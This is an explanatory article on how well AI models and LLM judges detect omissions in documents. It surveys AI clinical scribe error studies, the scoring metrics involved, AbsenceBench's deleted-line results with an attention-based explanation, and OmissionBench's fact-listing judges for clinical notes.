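# Detecting what is missing when AI systems review documents and plans

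## What an omission is and how AI review is scored

Document review means reading a text on someone else's behalf and reporting its faults. Lawyers review contracts, auditors review company accounts, and ethics boards review research protocols. People now give some of this work to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The faults can be errors in the text, such as a wrong dose, an invented date or a clause that contradicts another, or they can be omissions, where something the text should include is missing. For example, a discharge letter may be accurate in every sentence but omit the patient's penicillin allergy.

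### Missing by what standard

An omission is something a document should contain, according to a stated standard, but does not. A commission error is something wrong in the document, whether the writer added it or altered it. An essential is an item whose absence would matter to someone relying on the document. How much the absence must matter is a question of materiality, for which securities law has a developed test.

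The words "by a stated standard" are necessary because every document leaves out nearly everything. A bread recipe can leave out the capital of Peru without causing the cook a problem, but it can't leave out the yeast, and only someone who knows what bread needs can tell the two cases apart. If E is the set of essentials and D is the set of things the document contains, what is missing is E minus D. A reviewer cannot work out E from the document alone, and two people with different lists of essentials will find different omissions in the same text.

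A partial exception is a contract that refers to a "Schedule B" that isn't attached, since a reader can see the gap from the reference alone. *Improving Requirements Completeness*, a 2023 paper on the documents that specify what a program must do, distinguishes internal completeness, which a reader can judge from the document alone, from external completeness, which means covering everything that outside sources of knowledge suggest. External completeness can only be judged against a particular list, because the outside sources may have gaps and there may be no one who knows every source.

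### Where the list of essentials comes from

The easiest case is when the reviewer has the original document. For example, a landlord sends out a tenancy agreement, and it comes back signed but with one paragraph missing. Here E is the original, every line counts, and a word processor's compare function will find the gap in a second. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this task, using lines deleted from poems, number sequences and code changes.

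Finding an omission is harder when the reviewer can check the document only against its source text, the record from which someone made it. For example, a reviewer might check the minutes of a meeting against a recording. Good minutes leave out most of what people said, so a line-by-line comparison doesn't help. The reviewer has to work out which parts of the recording belonged in the minutes (the decision to postpone the launch did, the talk about parking did not) and then look for each of them in whatever wording the minute-taker chose. Doctors face the same task when they use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) presents OmissionBench, a test set built from such consultations to measure whether models can do this.

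The hardest case is a document with no original and no source text, where only an outside standard determines what should be there. Suppose a company plans to move its customer database to a new system over a weekend. The plan has steps for copying the data, switching over, testing, and telling staff on Monday. It has no rollback step, which would explain how to return to the old system if the new one fails. Every step in the plan is sensible and none contradicts another. No earlier draft or meeting recording mentions a rollback step either. An experienced engineer notices the gap because she checks the plan against her own list of what such plans need, but a colleague with different experience might use a somewhat different list.

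These are different tasks, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others. A model can find every deleted line by comparing the document with the original, so its success doesn't show that it can identify what a migration plan requires.

### Omissions in AI-drafted clinical notes

Much of the research counting omissions in AI-written documents is in medicine, because AI scribes came into wide use quickly and a wrong note can hurt someone. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Researchers and medical residents read the scripts aloud to two commercial scribes, and the residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

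*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) tested ChatGPT-4, now an old model, on transcripts of 14 simulated visits. Two clinical experts listed the elements each note should report, and the model wrote three notes from each transcript. Omissions made up 86.3% of the errors. One note on a patient with pneumonia left out the recommendation to admit the patient to hospital. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribe products on audio of simulated visits, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors on average. Anderson and colleagues judged 13 errors capable of causing severe harm or death, and nine of these involved omissions. In one case, two of the products left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The second study took its cases and lists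 of key elements from the earlier ChatGPT work, so the two percentages are not fully independent.

All three studies used scripted or simulated conversations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in working clinics, where physicians rated 356 drafts of their own patients' notes. Accidental omissions were again the most frequent error, appearing in 18% of notes, while invented content appeared in 11.5%. Physicians judged omissions by their own standard, since the survey asked whether the draft left out information they would have included.

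By contrast, a larger audit found fewer omissions than wrong statements or additions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and verified 618 errors in 565 notes, of which 23.1% were omissions, 33.5% wrong statements and 29.3% additions. The method explains much of the difference. AI models proposed candidate errors, and a panel of other AI calls, instructed to reject any candidate they defensibly could, decided which to count. The panel upheld 24.6% of the alleged fabrications and 6.1% of the alleged omissions. It is easy to confirm that a drug in the note never came up in the conversation, but whether the note needed to mention a particular symptom is arguable, and the panel's instructions led it to reject arguable omissions.

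Fox and colleagues also checked a sample of 40 rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. An auditor who expects allergies under the allergy heading would have counted some of those as omissions. So E minus D also involves a judgement about D, because someone has to decide whether a fact in the wrong place is in the document.

In the evidence so far, omissions are the most common error when clinicians count the errors, but their exact share of all errors depends heavily on who counts and by what rule. The share of notes with at least one omission appears to vary less. Fox and colleagues found it was 15.4%, close to the 18% in the clinic pilot, although the two studies used very different methods.

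Biro and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues point out that omissions may be especially hard for the signing doctor to catch. The doctor can see a wrong statement on the page, but has to remember the conversation, perhaps several patients later, to notice an omission. This is one reason to want a second reader, and the cheapest option is another model.

### Models as reviewers and judges

To use a model as a reviewer, someone prompts it with the document and an instruction such as "list the faults in this plan". An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or check a text. According to *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the practice, a judge typically receives the text, a set of criteria and a mode of evaluation: scoring one text alone, comparing two, or ranking several. It may also receive a reference, such as a model answer. Different modes can produce inconsistent results. For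 example, a judge may score one text 5 and another 4, yet not choose the first in a direct comparison.

In research on AI review, one model often reviews the document and a second model grades the review. A low score can then mean that the reviewing model missed something, or that the grading model failed to recognise a correct finding in unfamiliar words.

Judges often grade an answer or a review against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The idea comes from educational testing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says the criteria in a good rubric are explicit, organised, independent of one another and separately checkable. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts wrote criteria that each cover a single point, are either true or false of an answer, and carry a weight between −10 and 10. Judges still make errors when they apply fine-grained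 criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested leading models at checking such criteria on research and coding tasks and found substantial noise.

An answer key is the list of faults, or of acceptable answers, against which researchers score a reviewer or model. For the database plan, the key might list only the missing rollback step. A reviewer that complains about a vague timetable but never mentions rollback would then score zero, even if the complaint is fair.

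The wording of the question also matters. An open question, such as "Is anything missing from this plan?", names no candidates, so the reviewer has to come up with E and then subtract D. A presence check is a yes-or-no question about one named item, such as "Does this plan include a step for returning to the old system if the new one fails?" Somebody else has already supplied that element of E, and the reviewer only has to look for it. A high score on presence checks therefore partly reflects the work of whoever wrote the list of items.

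### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose a researcher takes 100 complete project plans and makes a flawed copy of each by removing one essential element. A reviewer reads all 200 plans, one at a time, and either flags each as incomplete or passes it. It flags 40 of the flawed plans and 32 of the complete ones.

The reviewer's detection rate, the share of flawed documents it flags, is 40%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of complete documents it flags, is 32%. Because the two rates are so close, the detection rate alone makes the reviewer look better at finding omissions than it may be. The eight-point gap could be due to chance. If we treat the 200 plans as independent, a reviewer that couldn't detect omissions but flagged plans at the same overall rate would show a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in four.

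Researchers often report a single number, F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 out of 72, or 0.56. Recall is the detection rate under another name, 0.40. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of flawed plans the reviewer flagged (40), FP is the number of complete plans it flagged (32), and FN is the number of flawed plans it passed (60). The F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 80/172, or 0.47.

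F1 is useful when a reviewer has to name the missing items. Fu and colleagues chose it because a model could get perfect recall on deleted lines by copying out the whole original, and F1 penalises the model for listing lines that were never missing. F1 can mislead badly when the reviewer only flags whether something is missing. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by flagging every case. On the 200 plans, flagging everything scores 0.67, and even tossing a coin for each plan scores slightly higher than our reviewer.

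| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 40% | 32% | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| A fair coin (expected) | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flagging every plan | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Paired discrimination, shown in the last column, is harder to game. It measures how often a judge scores a flawed document below its complete twin, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. With yes-or-no flags, a pair is a win if the reviewer flags only the flawed plan, a loss if the reviewer flags only the twin, and a tie otherwise. Here the reviewer flagged 40 of the 100 flawed plans and 32 of the 100 twins, so wins exceed losses by 8, regardless of which plans were flagged. The score is half the pairs plus half that difference, divided by the number of pairs, or (50 + 4) / 100 = 0.54.

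These numbers are close to those of one judge that Fox and colleagues tested on OmissionBench. It flagged 40.3% of notes with an omission and 31.8% of complete notes, and its paired discrimination was 0.539.

A judge can get a perfect score on paired discrimination without ever flagging a flawed plan. If it gives every flawed plan 7 out of 10 and every twin 8, it scores 1.0, but it will flag none of them if it only flags plans that score below 5. Outside a test, there is also no twin to compare with. Paired discrimination shows whether a judge's scores carry any information about the omission, while detection and false alarms show how useful its flags would be in practice.

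Scorers also need to check the stated reason for each flag against the document and the answer key, or they will miss two kinds of mistakes. The reviewer may flag a flawed plan for a reason unrelated to the flaw, such as a short budget section, and the detection rate will still count this as a success. The reviewer may also make a false absence claim, reporting that an item is missing when it is in the document.

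Half the plans in the example were flawed, a proportion that is convenient for testing but probably not typical of most offices. If one plan in ten lacked an essential element, the same reviewer would flag 328 plans out of 1,000. Of those, 40 would be flawed and 288 would be complete. The reviewer would miss the other 60 flawed plans.

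## AbsenceBench: finding deleted lines with the original in view

Fu and colleagues released AbsenceBench in June 2025 to measure how well language models find omissions when given the original document. Models at the time did surprisingly badly. The paper suggested that their attention mechanism has trouble with gaps, and Fox and colleagues have since used this to explain why models miss omissions in clinical notes. The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence that models did badly, and the scores are now old.

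### How the test works

Each item starts with a complete document. The researchers delete about a tenth of its lines, give the model both versions, and ask it to list the deleted lines. There are 4,302 items of three kinds:

- Poems from a Project Gutenberg collection, cut to between 100 and 1,000 lines.
- Computer-generated number sequences in ascending, descending or random order.
- Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, from 20 busy projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers deleted only lines that the pull request adds or removes, and only lines that occur once, so the right answer is unambiguous.

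The two versions together average about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments), and every model tested could accept at least 32,000.

In the prompt for poems, a student has recited a poem from memory and wants to know which lines are missing. One recitation contains these two lines:

> And so, to you, who always were
> In memory of early times

In one example, the line "To me, I give these weedy rhymes" has been deleted from a poem, and the correct answer is that line. In the prompt for pull requests, a developer has edited a project's history and wants to check that no changes were lost. One pull request example is a list of character replacements that is missing its line for the "<" sign, though the remaining lines still look like a complete list.

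A program checks the model's answer for the exact text of each line and computes micro F1, which totals the correct, wrong and missed lines across all items before applying the F1 formula. Suppose a poem is missing 20 of its 200 lines, and a model lists 15 of them plus 5 that were never missing. Its F1 on that poem is (2 × 15) / (2 × 15 + 5 + 5), or 75%. A model that copied out the whole original would score (2 × 20) / (2 × 20 + 180), or about 18%, which is a useful baseline for the poems and number sequences.

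### The 2025 scores

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models. They ran two of them both with and without reasoning, a mode in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table gives some of the F1 scores, in percent.

| Model | Average | Pull requests | Number sequences | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
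| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 91.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 26.2 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 29.0 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 30.4 | 23.1 | 29.5 | 38.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 4.9 |

The best model averaged 71.2% on AbsenceBench, and no model scored above 40% on pull requests. On the poems, Mixtral scored lower than it would have by copying out each poem in full as its answer. Yet Mixtral gets a perfect score with texts of similar length on the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a tester hides an out-of-place sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it.

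Reasoning helped only a little. In the two models tested with and without it, reasoning raised the average score by about five points, a relative gain of 7.9%. It used roughly 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than both versions of the document combined. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were reconstructing the original document in their reasoning. That could help with finding deleted lines but would do little to identify an idea that a document lacks.

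Scores also depended on where the instructions appeared in the prompt. In a follow-up with three of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1% when the instructions came after the two texts instead of before them.

The follow-up also varied the share of deleted lines from none to half, and models scored worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavy deletion leaves longer runs of consecutive missing lines, which a model can copy from the original in one go, while scattered deletions keep interrupting the copying. Some of the effect may also come from how F1 is calculated. A model that always finds 80% of the deleted lines and wrongly lists 5% of the others would have an F1 of 71% on a 200-line poem with 20 deletions and 86% with 100 deletions, although it is equally good at the task in both cases.

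### Inserted lines are easier to find

To check whether the models were simply bad at comparing two long texts, Fu and colleagues ran the test in reverse on three models, using the poems and pull requests. They added about as many lines as they had deleted in the original test, taking them from a Harry Potter dataset, and asked the models to list the additions. All three models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the pull requests. On deletions, the same models scored an average of 56.9 percentage points lower.

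The 56.9-point gap is large, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of it comes from absence and how much from the inserted lines being conspicuous. A line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem or a piece of code, and the prompt identified the extra lines as related to Harry Potter, so a model could find them without looking at the original. A closer control would swap the two versions, using the shortened poem as the "original" and the full poem as the recitation. The extra lines would then fit their surroundings, and a model could find them only by comparing the two versions.

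### The attention hypothesis

Fu and colleagues' explanation starts from how a transformer, the usual design for a language model, uses its input. For every token the model computes a key, which works like a label for what the token offers, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. It also computes a query for the token it is currently processing, which represents what that token needs from the text so far. The model compares the query with each available key and turns the match scores into weights. For a query q and keys k₁ to kₙ, the weight on token j is, leaving out a scaling constant,

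wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / (exp(q · k₁) + … + exp(q · kₙ))

The model then averages the values using these weights, so a token whose key matches the query well contributes most to the result.

Each token in an inserted line has a key that an attention query can match. A deleted line leaves no tokens in the shortened version, so there is no key at the gap to receive attention weight. The line still has keys in the original, but so do all the lines that weren't deleted. It differs from them in having no counterpart in the shortened version. Because attention weights always add up to 1, a search for that counterpart returns a blend of the closest matches, even when none of them is a good match.

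The abstract presents this as a fundamental limitation of transformers, but the body of the paper calls it an initial hypothesis. The more cautious description seems right, because research on the inner workings of models gives two reasons to doubt the stronger claim.

First, the text just after a gap may hold a clue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, describes induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains A B C and later A B again, an induction head at the second B attends to C and helps the model predict that C comes next. A recitation repeats a poem in this way, so at the end of the line before a gap, the same mechanism should lead the model to predict the deleted line, but the next token will be something else. Because that token is present and has a key, a model could in principle learn to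 detect the mismatch. AbsenceBench doesn't show whether models do.

Second, attention can represent some absences. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) examined features, the patterns that parts of a model respond to. One feature is active when a certain combination of tokens appears without the word "twitter". If "twitter" is present, it draws attention away from the token that matters and suppresses the feature, so an active feature indicates that "twitter" is absent. This works for one word that the model has learned to detect, a much narrower task than spotting any missing line in any poem. But it rules out the explanation that attention can't register absence at all.

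### The placeholder experiment

To test the hypothesis, Fu and colleagues replaced each deleted line with either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores. Scores rose by a relative 35.7%, or about 16 points, on average across the two placeholders and three models. The worded placeholder worked better than the underscores. The table shows its effect alongside the scores for inserted lines.

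| Model and material | Deleted lines | Deleted lines with "missing line" marker | Inserted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, poems | 73.5 | 87.4 | 99.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pull requests | 35.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, poems | 30.2 | 50.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, pull requests | 31.3 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, poems | 32.8 | 60.7 | 99.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, pull requests | 29.0 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

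The improvement appears in every row, and the hypothesis predicts it. Fox and colleagues write that the experiment confirmed the attention account, but it doesn't settle the matter. Besides giving the model a key to attend to, a placeholder marks where each gap is, so the model only has to look up what stands between two neighbouring lines in the original. Knowing where the gaps are would help any reader, including a person.

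The hypothesis also leaves much of the failure unexplained. Marking the gaps mostly didn't bring scores close to those for inserted lines, as it should have if the lack of a key were the whole problem. GPT-4.1-mini scored only 50.4% on poems even when every gap had a label. Listing missing items may be hard in itself, as *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found for answer keys.

A better experiment would put the same neutral marker between every pair of adjacent lines, whether or not anything was missing there. Each gap would then have a key for attention to match, but the markers wouldn't reveal where lines had been deleted. If scores still rose, the attention hypothesis would have much stronger support.

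### Newer scores

Nobody appears to have published an AbsenceBench score for a model released in late 2025 or 2026. The project's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models in June 2026.

The one newer run comes from *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a machine-readable format for describing benchmarks and used AbsenceBench as one of five test cases. The run used Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model that later Claude models have replaced. With the original prompts, on 3,278 items, it scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on number sequences and 44.7% on pull requests.

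These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones. In the first full run, the score pooled over all items was 71.3%. The researchers then split the work into batches, checked that each batch returned the right number of answers in the right order, and reran some batches, which raised the pooled score to 96.1%. Still, a model that is no longer new seems close to solving two of the three tasks.

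On pull requests, the model listed almost every deleted line, with a recall of 99.9%. Its precision was only 28.8%, because it listed about 13 lines per pull request when fewer than 4 were missing. With a more generic prompt that didn't tell it to look only at changed lines, it listed 26 lines on average and its F1 fell to 23.4%. At least for this model, ruling out lines that were still present seems to have been harder than finding deleted ones.

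Newer models still have trouble recognizing when something is missing from a picture. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on images from which the researchers had removed an essential part of an object. The models correctly answered that the part was not visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of cases, compared with 97.6% for human annotators. On the unedited images, the models were right at least 94.2% of the time. Unlike in AbsenceBench, the models have no original to compare, and the question names the missing part. The attention hypothesis also fits these results poorly, since an edited picture still has something where the part used to be. The models may report the part because such objects usually have it.

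### What a file-comparison program changes

Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve their whole benchmark. Programmers have long used such programs, called diff tools, to list the lines that differ between two files. An AI agent that can run software can use one too, in which case a low AbsenceBench score hardly matters.

Some systems already divide the work this way. In *VersionRAG* (2025), which answers questions about documents that exist in several versions, a program compares consecutive versions line by line, and a language model then describes each difference. *Metag* (2026) uses a diff program to find what researchers changed between the submitted and revised versions of their papers. The program's output marks each deletion, as Fu and colleagues' placeholders do, but nobody has to know beforehand what was deleted. Dedicated programs can also compare texts better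 than a language model. *BDiff* (2025) presents one that recognises changes to whole blocks of text and gave better results than five existing tools, including language models.

The benchmark is still informative about unaided reading. Someone who pastes two versions of a contract into a chatbot and asks what has gone missing may get an answer from a model that never ran a comparison. The 2025 results show that a model can give an incomplete list even when both texts are in full view and well within its length limit, and that a perfect needle-in-a-haystack score does not rule this out. How often current models make the same mistake is unknown. Fu and colleagues argue that models fail for different reasons than humans, but they tested no human readers, so it is also unclear how people would do.

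The results are much weaker evidence of how well models notice missing ideas, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. They call the benchmark "merely a necessary bar", but a model might not need to pass it to do this well. An engineer who spots a missing rollback step in a migration plan might do badly at finding 20 missing lines in a long poem, and a model could have the same mix of abilities.

A diff program can't find omissions when there is no original to compare against, as with the migration plan or a clinical note. Placeholders don't help either because, as Fox and colleagues note, anyone who knew where to put one would already have found the omission.

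## OmissionBench: finding facts left out of clinical notes

OmissionBench, which Fox and colleagues released in August 2026, tests judges that have the transcript and the note but no original note to compare against. Most did little better than chance. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the best version still missed almost two-thirds of the notes with an omission.

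### Building notes with a known gap

The test needs pairs of notes that differ by one fact. Two public sets of mock consultations with clinicians' notes, one from UK general practice and one from US clinics, were considered as a starting point. When a model compared 98 of these notes with their transcripts, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 in the UK notes and 7.1 in the US ones. One note recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. The comparison was strict, and the UK notes are brief by design, but a judge scored against these notes would still often be marked wrong for correct answers.

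Fox and colleagues therefore made a fact sheet from each transcript. A model that saw no note listed the facts a complete note should contain, with a supporting quote for each, and three further model calls checked the list. The researchers had also written some consultations themselves, with their own fact sheets. On 27 of these, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts in the researchers' sheets. It also listed about 42 facts per consultation, compared with the researchers' 24, so another pass picked out the core facts that a competent clinician would expect to see. This reduced the averages to between 25 and 33, which is still a slightly stricter standard than the researchers' own.

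A model then corrected the clinicians' notes against the fact sheets to produce the complete twins. Each flawed copy has one fact removed, added or altered. Scoring used 495 of the 500 released pairs, 293 with omissions and 202 with commission errors. These 495 pairs share 112 complete twins.

The omissions come in three kinds, according to how much of the fact remains in the note. For example, a positive Murphy's sign (pain when a doctor presses below the right ribs as the patient breathes in) suggests an inflamed gallbladder. A note might record this sign under "Examination" and mention it again in the reasoning for the diagnosis.

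| What survives | Pairs | How the flawed note might look |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | Neither section mentions the sign |
| A fragment | 86 | The note says the abdomen was tender but not that the sign was positive |
| A restatement | 57 | "Examination" leaves the sign out, but the reasoning still cites it |

Removing every trace of a fact from a note was difficult. Two models from different companies checked 126 attempts, with an extra model call to settle disagreements, and 55 (44%) failed, some for more than one reason. In 29 of them the fact was still somewhere in the note, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally. Other attempts removed neighbouring facts too, or deleted a passage that didn't state the target fact.

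Some targets bundled several facts together, such as a patient's whole medical and surgical history, which made a clean removal almost impossible. Fox and colleagues call this the biggest single cause of failure they identified, and it mostly explains the attempts that removed too much. Clinical notes also often state a fact more than once, which makes it easy to leave a trace behind. In the complete notes, 32% of the 1,791 facts that the researchers located appeared in more than one place. The researchers discarded the failed pairs. Removals that deliberately left a trace passed more often (114 of 151 attempts), so a benchmark made only of complete removals would leave out a common kind of omission.

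### Agreeing on what matters

Each fact has a severity grade: critical, supporting or peripheral. At first, two models from the same family graded 171 details without written guidance and agreed on 66% of them. That sounds reasonable, but two graders who both call most things critical will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. The models' kappa was 0.18, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. One model was also consistently harsher, grading as critical 37 of 52 details that the other graded supporting.

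Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric for grading facts, with questions to answer in order. A fact is critical if the error would plausibly lead the next clinician to do something different, or if it removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk. The fact is supporting if the error only weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who is unsure between two grades chooses the lower one.

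With the rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details. This comparison somewhat overstates the rubric's effect, because the models and most of the details had also changed. On a set matched to the first one, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is still a large improvement.

Models can agree on a wrong grade, so two clinicians also graded facts without seeing the models' answers. A physician among the authors gave the same grade as the models on 14 of 20 facts, and a clinician with no other part in the study did so on 9 of 12 findings from the companion census. Every disagreement was by one grade.

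### How the judges did

Fox and colleagues built eight judges by varying three settings, each with two options. A judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note (accuracy), or also whether the note left out anything important (completeness). It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once, or eight times with the answers combined. All eight judges used GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 is older than OpenAI's current GPT-6 series.

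| Judge | Paired discrimination, commission errors | Paired discrimination, omissions | Omission detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy, yes/no, eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
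| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on commission errors, but only from 0.50 (chance) to 0.63 on omissions. The first four judges had no instruction to look for omissions, so their low scores are unsurprising. The last four had one, but the best of them reached only 0.634. None of the eight clearly flagged more flawed notes than complete ones while keeping false alarms at or below 10%, the limit Fox and colleagues set for practical use.

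The size of the gap depends on the prompt. A judge with a longer handwritten prompt and eight worked examples, all about omissions, scored 0.639 on omissions and 0.754 on commission errors. The gap was smaller mainly because this judge was worse at finding commission errors.

How well omissions are detected also depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.683 on omissions and 0.961 on commission errors with the prompt that asks once for a score on accuracy and completeness. It flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the complete ones. So omissions were harder to detect than commission errors for a second model family too, but the finding that a single reading of the whole note can't usefully detect omissions did not hold for it. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, which may account for some of the improvement.

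### Why more flags didn't mean better detection

The table also shows that the three choices helped only a little. On average, asking about completeness and using a score instead of a yes-or-no answer each raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.05, and asking eight times raised it by 0.04.

Asking about completeness raised the detection rate of the judge that gave a single yes-or-no answer from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%. We can think of a judge as scoring each note on how likely it is to be flawed, then flagging those above a cut-off. If flawed and complete notes get similar scores, lowering the cut-off flags more of both. Better detection requires separation, which means that flawed notes score higher than complete ones.

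Fox and colleagues also tested the judge on MEDEC, a benchmark by Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) whose texts are either correct or contain one wrong statement, with no planted omissions. Adding an instruction about completeness to the judge's prompt raised the share of flawed texts it flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but also raised the share of correct texts it flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the cut-offs were set so that the judge flagged 10% of correct texts with either prompt, it caught the same share of flawed texts with both. The instruction had made the judge more likely to flag any text, whether flawed or correct.

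Changing the prompt's wording worked slightly better in one case. The researchers' company uses a judge whose prompt says that omissions are not errors. Deleting that sentence didn't help, but replacing it with an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%. Paired discrimination was still only 0.556.

Fox and colleagues also tried to optimise prompts automatically with GEPA (Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a method in which one model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt, keeping rewrites that score better. In the most careful of three attempts, the best new prompt for a whole-note judge gained 7.3 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations used to choose it. On 47 new consultations it gained 0.4 points, far less than the judge's normal variation between runs. The 20 consultations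 were too few to show whether a prompt was better or had scored well by chance.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues think the problem is asking the judge an open question, because an omission leaves no text to examine. They link this to the attention hypothesis from AbsenceBench, but their remedy, presence checks, doesn't depend on that hypothesis. These checks give the judge specific facts to look for, which the transcript can supply.

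Before OmissionBench, *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) proposed splitting a doctor-patient conversation into facts and identifying which ones a summary leaves out. It estimated each fact's importance by simulating its effect on the list of possible diagnoses. Fox and colleagues tested whether this approach works where other judges fail, and examined how to turn the results into a decision about a note.

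The two methods tested differ in how they produce and check the list. The pipeline uses several model calls. The single-call method uses one prompt that tells the model to go through the transcript's facts and then check the note for them. GEPA had written that prompt in an earlier attempt. It performed poorly at first and became useful only once the model had a reasoning budget.

For example, one patient reported an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin during the consultation, but the flawed test note leaves it out.

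First, a model reads only the transcript and lists the facts in it, about 39 for an average consultation. Here the allergy is one of them. A second model removes unsupported, duplicate and unnecessary facts, then grades the remaining 38 or so for severity. It grades the allergy critical. A third model receives the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It marks the allergy absent. The second model then rechecks every absent fact, and can overrule the verdict only by quoting the words in the note that state the fact. It finds no such words for the allergy. Finally, a simple rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

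Anyone who receives the flag can see that the clindamycin allergy is missing and read the transcript line that mentions it. The best of the eight original judges passed this note in all three runs. A physician author who didn't know either judge's decision confirmed that the allergy was missing.

The single-call method gives one model both the transcript and the note. The prompt instructs the model to make a mental inventory of important facts, including allergies, and check whether a reader of the note would know them. It also instructs the model to look for claims in the note that the transcript doesn't support. The model then gives a score from 0 to 10, and any score below 10 flags the note. If the model detects the missing allergy, the prompt calls for a score low enough to send the note to a human. The prompt also requests a list of problems, but the flagging rule uses only the score,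 and Fox and colleagues treat the flag as a bare number. A reviewer who receives only a score of 6 may have to compare the whole note with the transcript.

| | Pipeline | Single-call method |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% (72 of 293) | 36.9% (108 of 293) |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% (3 of 112) | 6.2% (7 of 112) |
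| What the flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Both methods are much better than the original eight judges, but even the single-call method missed about two in five critical omissions. Each call costs 4.6 cents, but the figures in the table come from a majority vote over three calls, which costs about 14 cents a note. The pipeline costs 45 cents a note.

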